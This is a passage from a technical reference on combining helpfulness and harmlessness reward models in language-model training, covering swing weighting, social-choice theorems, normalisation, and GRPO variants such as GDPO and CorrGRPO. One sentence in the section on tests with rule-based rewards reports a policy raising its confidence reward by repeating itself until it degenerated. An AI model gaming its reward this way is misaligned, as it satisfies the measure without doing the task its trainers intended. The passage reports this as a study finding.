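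Tuning is least satisfactory when the weights are supposed to mean something. Suppose the two rewards represent groups that make up 60% and 40% of the population, so the team sets the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. If the team then adjusts them until the outputs look right, the weights no longer represent population shares.

Leaving the weights alone doesn't help if the units differ. Suppose the larger group, with weight 0.6, prefers y₁ by 1 point, and the smaller group, with weight 0.4, prefers y₂ by 2 points. The weighted sum then favours y₂ by 0.8 to 0.6, possibly only because the smaller group's members answered more consistently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for such differences in consistency with a noise level that depends on who gives the feedback.

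Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that observing people's behavior wouldn't determine the units either, because even if each person acted perfectly on their own values, an observer could not tell a person's reward function from the same function doubled. Absolute ratings have a similar limit. *TIGER* (2026), which learns individual researchers' taste in research ideas, converts its scores back to the researchers' own rating scale of −2 to 2 but does not adjust them to be comparable across researchers. That is enough to serve each researcher separately, but a 2 from one may still mean more than a 2 from another.

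Population shares can be applied to the policy's probabilities instead of to rewards. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups people by their favourite answer and requires the policy to give each group's favourite a probability of at least some positive fraction of the group's share. Standard RLHF without a KL penalty fails this requirement however small the fraction, because if 50.1% of people favour y₁ and 49.9% favour y₂, it gives y₁ every time. The requirement is based on numbers of people, so it needs no unit of reward. However, different populations can produce the same pairwise comparison results, so the comparisons don't fully determine the shares, and Kim and colleagues work with the whole range of shares that fit the data.

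### Asking what a change is worth

Swing weighting is an established way to set weights in multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends it, and warns that a unit on one scale does not necessarily equal a unit on another. On each criterion, participants score the worst option 0, the best 100, and the rest in between. They then decide which criterion's swing from worst to best matters most and give it a weight of 100, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50.

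The guidance says that weights must not reflect importance alone. A family buying a car may care a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight.

In the locked car example, helpfulness swings by 8 points, from D to A, and harmlessness by 2 points, from A to D. If a panel decides that the two swings matter equally, 2 points of harmlessness are worth 8 of helpfulness, so λ is 4 and B wins. "Equal weights" is meaningful here because the panel has read the answers and compared two changes. If the panel instead gives the harmlessness swing 100 and the helpfulness swing 80, λ is 5 and C wins. The choice of unit doesn't affect the result, because if a new reward model triples the harmlessness scores, the same swing covers 6 points and each point is worth a third as much.

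The weights depend on which answers the panel saw. If someone adds a fifth answer that is far more harmful than A, the harmlessness swing grows and its weight should grow with it. People tend to adjust their weights too little. Researchers measure this with an index that is 1 if people change their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't change them at all. Fischer compared three ways of asking people for weights in the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the index for those experiments as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they traded one criterion against another. The average was 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute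 Utility Measurements*. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found almost no adjustment in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978), and suggested that people have a plausible range in mind and stick to it.

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0, even though the most expensive costs just $200 more and is better on everything else. Fully adjusted weights reverse the result, but the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9 with the weights Monat gives for an index of 0.62, which is typical of swing weighting.

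Monat would set the ends of each scale at the best and worst outcomes the decision-maker can imagine, regardless of the options being compared, and keep ordinary importance weights. This relies on people having those same ends in mind when they judge importance. A team training a language model could instead keep a fixed set of example answers and ask its panel about swings between them. The choice of procedure would still matter. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) found that swing weighting and another common method, which start participants from different points, produce different degrees of anchoring on the starting value. But Fischer's results are a good reason to ask people about specific changes rather than importance.

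### Weights from the spread of the ratings

Some developers get the weights from the scores themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, argue that tuned weights often generalise poorly and need recalibrating for each dataset. Their alternative, ENCORE, combines ratings on separate safety rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language. A language model rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each of ten rules. Li and colleagues then computed the entropy of each rule's ratings,

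H = −Σ p·log p,

where p is the share of ratings at each value. Entropy is low when the ratings cluster on a few values and high when they spread evenly over many. Across the ten rules, entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with how often a rule picked the answer people preferred. ENCORE therefore makes each weight proportional to exp(−H/2), so that one extra unit of entropy cuts a rule's weight by 39%.

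On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ENCORE chose the better answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five sets of test pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, it rose by at most 2 points.

ENCORE would not correct for a difference in units. If someone tripled every rating on one rule, the shares p would stay the same, and so would the entropy and the weight, so the rule would count three times as much. The method works here because one judge rated every rule on the same scale under the same instructions. Separately trained Bradley–Terry rewards have no common scale.

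Entropy also has no direct connection to how much a rule matters. A rule on which every answer gets the same rating has zero entropy and receives the largest weight, whereas swing weighting would give it almost none. Li and colleagues think that a capable judge is unlikely to give constant ratings, and that such ratings may reflect a confident judgement. A rule with constant ratings couldn't change the order of the answers, but because the weights add up to one, it would reduce the weight on the other rules and shrink the gaps between answers, much as a larger β would.

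Li and colleagues also prove that if developers started the weights near zero and trained them on preferences, the weight of a rule with maximal entropy would stay near zero. But they assume that such a rule does not rate better answers higher than worse ones. A rule could have maximal entropy, with its ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1, and still rank every pair correctly. The argument for ENCORE therefore depends on the observed correlation. They also found this correlation with a smaller judge from the same model family and with twenty rules instead of ten.

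## Which combination rules need which kind of comparison

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between the reward models' scales. A team that has none can use social choice theory, which studies how to turn several people's preferences into one decision, to find combination rules that work without one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating ethical principles as voters that each rank a model's answers. Reward models can fill the same role.

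### Arrow's theorem for rewards

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is about rules that use only rankings. Suppose two or more rewards each rank at least three answers, and a rule turns these rankings into an overall one. Arrow asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The overall ranking is complete (it compares every pair of answers) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).
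- If every reward ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking. This is the Pareto condition.
- The overall ranking of A and B depends only on how each reward ranks those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, the same reward always determines the order of any two answers, unless it ranks them equally. In the car example, a dictatorship of helpfulness picks A and a dictatorship of harmlessness picks D, so the compromises, B and C, never win.

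Dictatorship by a criterion is less objectionable than dictatorship by a person, and some teams may want harmlessness to come first. But they would then have to accept that even the smallest gain in harmlessness outweighs any loss of helpfulness.

The first condition is reasonable even for a team with just one pair of reward models, because the team applies the same rule to every prompt, and the rewards will agree on some prompts and conflict in many different ways on others.

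### Why scores alone don't help

Reward models produce scores, which contain more information than rankings. For example, helpfulness scores of 8, 5, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and D contain more information than the order alone. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules that use scores. He found that the extra information doesn't help if each reward's zero and unit can be set independently and Arrow's other conditions still hold.

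d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain Sen's reasoning. When a rule compares A with B, independence lets it use only two scores from each reward. An affine transformation can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, so 8 and 5 can become 100 and 0, or 1 and 0.9. Only the order survives. With a third score, the rule could use the fact that A is as far above B as B is above C, which remains true however we rescale helpfulness. But independence forbids it to look at C when it ranks A and B.

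Rescaling one reward can reverse a weighted sum's choice, as tripling the harmlessness scores did in the car example. If we multiply those scores by b, the sum prefers A to B when

3w₁ > 1.2·b·w₂.

If the choice must not depend on b, one of the weights has to be zero, and the other reward is then a dictator.

With two rewards, a short argument also rules out every rule except dictatorship, in which the same reward prevails in every conflict. It uses a slightly stronger Pareto condition, under which an answer ranks higher if it is better on one reward and no worse on the other. From this and independence, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that only the scores matter, not which answers have them. We can rescale any conflict in which helpfulness favours one answer and harmlessness the other into any other such conflict, so the rule must settle them all in favour of the same reward.

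The only other possibility is that every conflict ends in a tie, so A ties with B. An answer E with a helpfulness of 7 and a harmlessness of −1 also ties with B. By transitivity, A ties with E, which violates the Pareto condition because A is better on both rewards.

### What each kind of comparison allows

We can avoid dictatorship while keeping Arrow's other conditions only if scores are comparable across rewards in some way. d'Aspremont and Gevers define each kind of comparability by the changes to the scores that must leave the overall ranking the same. The more such changes there are, the less information a rule can use. A later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), notes that the framework also applies to decisions with several objectives.

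In the table, rᵢ is the score on reward i, and b and bᵢ are positive. Every row assumes independence and the stronger Pareto condition.

| Changes that must not affect the ranking | What we can compare across rewards | Rule that remains | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate increasing function for each reward | Nothing | Dictatorship | None |
| Separate zeros and units: aᵢ + bᵢ·rᵢ | Nothing | Dictatorship | None |
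| Separate zeros, common unit: aᵢ + b·rᵢ | Gaps | Sum | Anonymity for equal weights, or continuity for a weighted sum |
| The same increasing function for all rewards | Levels | Leximin | Anonymity, separability and a ban on leximax |
| Separate units, fixed zero: bᵢ·rᵢ, with all scores positive | Percentage changes | Product | Anonymity for equal exponents, or continuity for unequal ones |

**The sum.** Anonymity means that swapping the two rewards' scores on every answer leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two answers have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (8, 0) and (5, 3), so their totals are equal. Each reward's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 5 from both helpfulness scores without changing the ranking. The scores become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and since swapping the rewards turns each pair into the other, anonymity makes the answers tie. Any two answers with equal totals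 tie for the same reason, and the Pareto condition then puts higher totals first.

Fairness requires anonymity among people, but anonymity is harder to defend for helpfulness and harmlessness, since a team has no obvious need to treat them as interchangeable. A team can replace it with continuity, which means that a small enough change in the scores cannot reverse a strict ranking. The result is a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

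The same argument works for the **product**, with division instead of subtraction. Two answers that score (8, 1) and (4, 2) both have a product of 8. Dividing their helpfulness scores by 4 gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are again mirror images.

d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their 1977 paper that a shared zero helps only if it stays fixed. For example, adding 10 to both rewards, doubling helpfulness, subtracting 10 from both, and then halving helpfulness adds 5 to helpfulness and leaves harmlessness unchanged. Each step only changes a unit or shifts the shared zero, but together they shift one zero without the other, so the zeros are separate.

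**Max-min and leximin.** If one answer scores (9, 0) and another scores (4, 4), the first has the higher sum, 9 to 8. If we take the square root of every score, the second has the higher sum, 4 to 3. The second ranks higher under max-min either way, because applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change which is lowest.

Plain max-min violates the stronger Pareto condition because it treats (1, 5) and (1, 3) as equal, while leximin ranks (1, 5) higher. To derive leximin, d'Aspremont and Gevers add separability, which requires that a reward giving every answer the same score not affect the ranking. When two rewards rank a pair of answers in opposite orders and one reward is lower than the other on both answers, the rule must then either always follow the lower reward or always follow the higher one. Always following the higher one produces leximax, which gives priority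 to the best-scoring reward, so they exclude it with a separate condition.

Moving the zero of one reward model's scale can change which response max-min picks, but not which response has the highest sum. On the raw scores in the car example, max-min picks C, whose lower score is 1.9. If we add 10 to every harmlessness score, it picks A, whose lower score is now 8. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the zero for any prompt, so it gives no reason to prefer either choice.

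If the rewards share both a zero and a unit, many more rules become available. One family in the 2002 survey sorts each answer's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight, with the plain sum and max-min as extreme cases. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that a shared zero and unit was the only natural assumption for anyone willing to make comparisons. They therefore rejected the argument that leximin is preferable because it needs less information than the sum. This seems right for rewards, because a panel that can say an answer is less harmless than it is helpful can probably also say something about the sizes of gaps.

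**Bradley–Terry rewards.** The fit sets each reward's unit by the annotators' noise and leaves its zero free. That unit reflects how consistent the annotators were, not how much they care about harm. A team can still decide to treat one unit of noise as equally important on both rewards. The third row of the table then applies and supports adding the scores, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that decision is reasonable.

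### What each method gives up

The methods in the rest of this reference all avoid dictatorship by relaxing a condition or adding information.

Normalisation violates independence. The simplest version rescales each reward so that the worst available answer gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the results. The original units need not be comparable because rescaling creates new ones, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note in their survey. But the new units depend on which other answers are available. Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst could change the order of the top options. Rules that add up ranks also violate independence.

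How much this matters depends on which answers are likely to be added. Conitzer and colleagues are especially concerned about near-copies, since a language model may well produce several versions of the same answer. An exact copy of an existing answer leaves the range of each reward unchanged, so it doesn't affect range normalisation. It can change the standard deviation and the number of answers that rank below another one.

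The product rule can satisfy independence, but it requires a zero point from outside the comparison data. In the survey's version of Nash bargaining, scores are gains over a fixed status quo, and the rule ranks only answers that improve on it for every reward. Max-min requires score levels to be comparable across rewards, so in practice someone has to decide which harmlessness score is as bad as a given helpfulness score.

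A Pareto front requires no comparison across rewards, and applying a separate increasing function to each reward doesn't change it. However, it doesn't give a complete ranking. All four answers to the car question are on the front, because each step from A to D increases harmlessness and reduces helpfulness, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Scores as a way round Arrow in alignment research

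Conitzer and colleagues propose two ways to add social choice to RLHF. In the first, several people rank the answers and a voting rule merges their rankings before the reward model is trained. Conitzer and colleagues accept that such a rule must weaken independence. In the second, a model predicts the rating that each member of a representative sample would give, and a welfare function combines the ratings into one reward. The paper doesn't specify which welfare function to use, so it also leaves open which kind of comparison the ratings must support.

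Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, are more cautious about what comparisons can supply. Their survey takes the highest average reward across people as a standard goal and explains that pooled comparisons cannot generally reveal which answer achieves it. Suppose annotators choose y₁ over y₂ 45% of the time. Here are two populations that would produce this result under the Bradley–Terry model:

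| Population | Average gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers y₂ by 0.2 points | 0.2 in favour of y₂ |
| 40% prefer y₁ by 5 points and 60% prefer y₂ by 2.34 points | 0.6 in favour of y₁ |

The problem arises even if one point of reward is worth the same for everyone. It would disappear only if choice probabilities increased linearly with the difference in reward.

The survey also covers guarantees on distortion, which is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward the policy achieves, in the worst case. Let η measure how sharply choices respond to reward gaps. When η is large and each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on pairwise preferences without first turning them into scores, reaches this limit. Without a KL penalty, standard reward learning's worst-case distortion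 is at least twice as high.

These results assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same η. The guarantees therefore depend on a shared scale that the comparisons did not establish.

Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons per annotator instead of one can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences under mild structural conditions. A team could then optimise other goals, such as the product of people's rewards. If one answer gives everyone a reward of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the sums are equal but the first answer has the higher product. But using the product also requires knowing where zero is on each person's reward scale, which can't be learned by comparing answers to the same prompt.

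A single reward model can also violate independence before it is combined with another. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn comparison answer. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. So when the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the choice of comparison answers can change the order of two answers as well as the gap between their scores. A team that adds such scores to avoid Arrow's theorem may already have lost independence when it trained the reward models.

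*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) takes Bradley–Terry scores as each person's utility and maximises a weighted sum of them. It justifies the sum with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If overall preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory, and rank two lotteries equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them, then a weighted sum of individual utilities must represent those preferences. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's applies to one fixed set of utilities and lets the weights change when someone rescales a utility. For the same reason, Harsanyi's theorem gives no meaning to equal weights.

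This difficulty affects how we interpret their results. They fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences differed mostly in magnitude, not direction. But under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a larger fitted magnitude may simply have answered more consistently.

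Wojtowicz and colleagues also study random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the answer that person would choose. It uses only the order of each person's preferences, so units don't matter. In the worst case it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility, although the loss was limited in their four datasets. If it chose between the two rewards in the car example with equal chances, it would give complete instructions half the time and refuse the other half, so it would never give either compromise.

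Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a common scale always exists. They argue that a single utility function overlooks values that people may be unable to compare, and they suggest vectors, intervals or partial orderings instead, which give up a complete ranking, as a Pareto front does. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Their position on what people value is reasonable, but the training algorithm still needs one number per answer, so a team that keeps its rewards as a vector has to settle the trade-off before training on them.

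## Normalising each reward before adding

Many teams would rather not choose an exchange rate by hand, and normalisation is the usual alternative. The team divides each reward by a measure of how widely its scores spread, s₁ for helpfulness and s₂ for harmlessness, and adds the results:

r₁/s₁ + r₂/s₂.

Multiplying the normalised sum by s₁ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives r₁ + (s₁/s₂)·r₂. One point of harmlessness is therefore worth s₁/s₂ points of helpfulness. The normalised sum still has an exchange rate, like λ in the car example, and the spread of the scores determines it.

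Normalising corrects one of the faults of raw sums. If clearer guidelines make annotators more consistent and every harmlessness gap doubles, s₂ doubles too, and the normalised scores don't change. This works only when every gap changes by the same factor, so normalising can't undo the uneven shrinking caused by pooling careful and careless annotators.

### Range, standard deviation or reference answers

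For the four answers about the locked car, helpfulness runs from 0 to 8 and harmlessness from 0 to 2, so range normalisation sets λ to 8/2 = 4. Answer B, which explains the general method, has the highest total by a narrow margin, at 5/8 + 1.2/2 = 1.225.

The other common choice is to subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 3.5 and harmlessness 0.92, so λ is 3.8, and B again has the highest total. The table also gives the totals recalculated without A (the complete instructions).

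| Answer | Range, all four | Range, without A | Deviation, all four | Deviation, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | – | −0.17 | – |
| B | **1.225** | 1.000 | **0.28** | −0.09 |
| C | 1.200 | **1.275** | 0.18 | **0.33** |
| D | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Implied λ | 4 | 6.25 | 3.80 | 5.77 |

Deleting A makes C, the referral to a locksmith, overtake B, even though A did not win under either method and the raw scores of B and C have not changed. Removing A cuts the range of helpfulness from 8 to 5 and the range of harmlessness from 2 to 0.8. Harmlessness loses a larger share of its range, so each point of it now counts for more relative to helpfulness. Normalisation can avoid dictatorship because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives in this way.

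In training, the policy samples a handful of answers to each prompt, so chance decides whether A is among them. Under deviation normalisation, B's total is positive when A is sampled, so training reinforces B, but negative when A is missing, so training discourages it. Any method that compares answers with their group's average will move B's score up or down depending on the other answers in the group, but a raw sum would at least always put B and C in the same order.

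Repeated answers also change the standard deviation, though not the range. If the policy gave ten answers to the car question, seven of them refusals like D and one each like A, B and C, the implied λ when normalising by the standard deviation would rise to 4.30 and C would narrowly win. B would still win when normalising by the range.

A team could instead scale the rewards using reference answers fixed in advance, but it needs more than one. Subtracting a single answer's score sets the zero but leaves the unit arbitrary, and dividing by that score requires a meaningful zero. If the team divides each reward by B's score, λ is 5/1.2 = 4.17 and B wins. The harmlessness scores would fit the comparisons equally well with 10 added to each, but λ would then be 5/11.2 = 0.45 and A would win.

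Two reference answers set the zero and the unit of each reward. With D at 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and A at 1 and 0, λ is 4 whether or not the policy samples A, so the order of B and C no longer depends on the sample. The order still depends on the references. If the team used B instead of A, λ would be 6.25 and C would win. The choice of references therefore sets the exchange rate, much as in swing weighting, but without anyone having to judge whether the two swings matter equally.

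### One prompt, a batch or a fixed set

The calculations so far used statistics from answers to a single prompt. This helps with learned rewards because a reward model's scale may differ between prompts, and normalising within each prompt removes that difference. But when the gaps between scores are small, we can't tell from the scores whether the model's scale is compressed for that prompt or the answers really are alike.

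Suppose the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, and four answers score 6, 4, 2 and 0 for helpfulness and 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06 for harmlessness. For the largest harmlessness gap, 0.06, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators would pick the safer answer 51.5% of the time. After normalisation the two rewards have equal spread and opposite orders, so every answer's total is zero and the policy learns nothing about which recipe is more helpful. A panel using swing weights would give harmlessness almost no weight on this prompt, because the least harmless recipe is almost as harmless as the most harmless one.

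*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on such noise for a single reward divided by its standard deviation. The bound applies to the error in the estimated training update and is inversely proportional to the reward's variance on that prompt. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

Taking the statistics from a whole batch of prompts avoids the pancake problem, because the pancake prompt's tiny harmlessness gaps barely affect the batch's spread. All prompts in the batch then have the same λ. However, the raw scores in a batch also differ because each prompt has its own arbitrary average level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that these differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance on HelpSteer2. If the share were 34% for the helpfulness model and 64% for the harmlessness model, including these differences would make λ about 26% lower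 than calculating it only from gaps within prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average first removes this error.

Computing λ from a fixed set of prompts and answers keeps it the same from batch to batch and lets a team recalculate it when a reward model changes. If retraining made the harmlessness model's gaps 20% smaller, recalculating λ would cancel the change, whereas a hand-tuned weight would no longer be right. However, the fixed set may not resemble what the policy writes. Statistics taken from current samples avoid this problem, but they shift as the policy changes.

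### Normalising before or after the sum

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, already divides by a standard deviation, so it may seem to take care of the units. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's weighted rewards to get a total R, and calculates an advantage:

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R).

The mean and standard deviation come from the group's totals. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

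If two answers in a group differ by Δ₁ in helpfulness and Δ₂ in harmlessness, their advantages differ by

(w₁·Δ₁ + w₂·Δ₂) / std(R).

Both rewards share the same denominator, so the exchange rate is still w₂/w₁. With equal weights, the car answers get advantages of 1.13, 0.45, −0.43 and −1.15. Tripling the harmlessness scores changes these to 0.38, 0.92, 0.11 and −1.41, so B replaces A at the top, as it would without GRPO's denominator.

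Dividing by std(R) changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small prediction reward at each step on top of the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them and cancelled out. Much of the remaining spread came from the prediction reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled that reward up to full size. Varying the prediction reward's coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference to the scaled values, and training collapsed every time.

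To change the exchange rate, the team has to normalise each reward before adding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate a separate advantage for each reward k,

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ),

and then add them up with weights. Finally, they rescale the totals by the mean and standard deviation of the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't inflate the advantages. This last step treats every answer in the batch alike, so the exchange rate on a prompt is (w₂/w₁)·(s₁/s₂), with the spreads taken from that prompt's group. For the car question, the totals before the batch step are the ones in the third column of the table above. GRPO would reinforce A more than any other answer, while GDPO would discourage it.

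Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the same formula with equal weights and without the batch step. They prove that applying an affine transformation to any of the rewards doesn't change the order of the advantages. Replacing r with a·r + b, where a is positive, gives

(a·r + b − a·mean(r) − b) / (a·std(r)) = (r − mean(r)) / std(r),

so in fact the advantages themselves stay the same. They also show that GRPO lacks this property. The proof doesn't conflict with Sen's result on dictatorship, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

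They also prove a result about how closely the advantage follows each reward. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71, or 1/√K each for K uncorrelated rewards. Some moral philosophers have defended equal variance as a way to give rival theories equal influence, but the proof doesn't imply that the rewards should have equal influence.

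### What the two-answer example leaves out

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a small example in which a model samples two answers, and each answer can earn up to two rewards worth one point each. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups because it divides by the spread of the totals. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. Under GDPO, an answer that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced more strongly than an answer that earns one.

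The example works well because the rewards agree. When a group has only two answers, normalising each reward separately turns any gap, large or small, into 0.71 and −0.71, so GDPO effectively counts how many rewards favour each answer. Suppose the group contains only A and B from the car question. A gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for harmlessness, B gets the reverse, and both total zero. With equal weights, two answers tie whenever the two rewards disagree about which is better, whether the harm involved is trivial or serious.

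In a second example, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all three have a total of 1. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero. The normalised values for the three answers are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, which cancel when added.

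GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal total reward when the rewards are not exact opposites. Suppose that one of four answers earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the answer with the first reward and 0.37 to each of the two with the second, because fewer answers earned the first reward and its spread is smaller. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training image-captioning models, proves more generally that answers with equal weighted sums get equal GRPO advantages but usually get different ones under separate normalisation, which it describes as retaining information about trade-offs.

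Normalising each reward before adding can separate answers that had equal weighted totals. This helps only if the spread of the scores is a better guide to the rewards' relative importance than the weights were. If the weights already reflect what the team wants, answers with equal totals are equally good, and training should treat them alike.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the spread depends on how many answers pass. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the normalised gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1.9. If 15 of the 16 meet the length limit, the normalised gap between an answer that meets it and one that doesn't is 4.0. Length then counts about twice as much as correctness on that prompt, only because nearly every answer met the limit.

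Normalising each reward separately gives a format reward more influence when all but one or two answers in a group earn it. This complicates one argument for the method. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, use it for a model that identifies things such as aircraft types and flower species in pictures. They are concerned that a format reward can saturate early and dominate the total, diluting rewards such as accuracy. But once every answer in a group earns the format reward, subtracting the mean removes it from GRPO's advantage.

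### Tests on rewards from fixed rules

Most of the evidence for separate normalisation comes from rewards that a program computes by fixed rules. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to call external tools such as search functions. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool names and parameters with a known solution. They sampled four answers per question, trained for 100 steps, and averaged the results over five runs on a standard function-calling test.

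| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The two rewards have different ranges, so this is a fair test of the method's main purpose. GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but the improvement was much smaller than GRPO's over the untrained model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% under GRPO to 40.9% under GDPO, and correct format rose from 81.6% to 82.2%.

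The 0% is harder to explain by units, since dropping std(R) doesn't change the relative weight of format and correctness on any prompt. A possible reason is that on some questions all four answers make equally bad tool calls and differ only in format. GRPO divides by std(R), which rescales that difference to unit standard deviation. Without the division, the difference is at most one point, while correctness gaps on other questions can reach six points and may outweigh it.

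Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition mathematics with two 0-or-1 rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B answered 29.8% correctly before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. The two rewards already had the same scale, so the improvement over GRPO can't have come from correcting mismatched units. It seems more likely to have come from the changing spread of the pass-or-fail rewards or the different weighting of prompts.

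Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without correct answers to check against. One reward was the share of sampled solutions that reached the same final answer, from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in each token, on a scale that depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. They normalised each reward separately to prevent this, but a model can still raise its confidence reward by repeating itself. The policy still degenerated at around step 240 until they added a penalty that targeted the tokens most responsible.

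Evidence from Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, suggests that the exchange rate may not be the main reason for such gains. They keep GRPO's numerator, the total reward minus its mean, and replace the denominator with

√(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ),

where ρₗₘ is the correlation between rewards l and m in the group, and each reward's correlation with itself is 1. A reward with a large scale can dominate GRPO's standard deviation, but it can't dominate this sum. The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so CorrGRPO leaves the exchange rate alone. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from the KL penalty, each prompt's update has the same direction as under GRPO and only its size changes.

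In the car example, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.96, so the denominator is √(2 − 1.93) = 0.27. A's advantage rises from 1.13 under GRPO to about 11 under CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO makes its largest updates on prompts where the rewards conflict, and on those prompts the arbitrary units determine which answer it reinforces.

CorrGRPO nevertheless did well in the paper's tests, which also used programmatic checks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with seven rewards for writing code solved 15.8% of the problems in a LeetCode test set with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 24.1% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO also had the best average across four coding tests at each of four model sizes.

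Some of this may come from smaller updates. The largest weight on any of the seven rewards was 0.6, so on a prompt where none of the rewards are negatively correlated, CorrGRPO's advantages are at most about a third as large as GRPO's. Hu and colleagues found that the models' outputs generally stayed varied for longer in training, which is consistent with smaller updates. A comparison against GRPO with scaled-down advantages would help separate the two explanations.

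### Conditioned rewards

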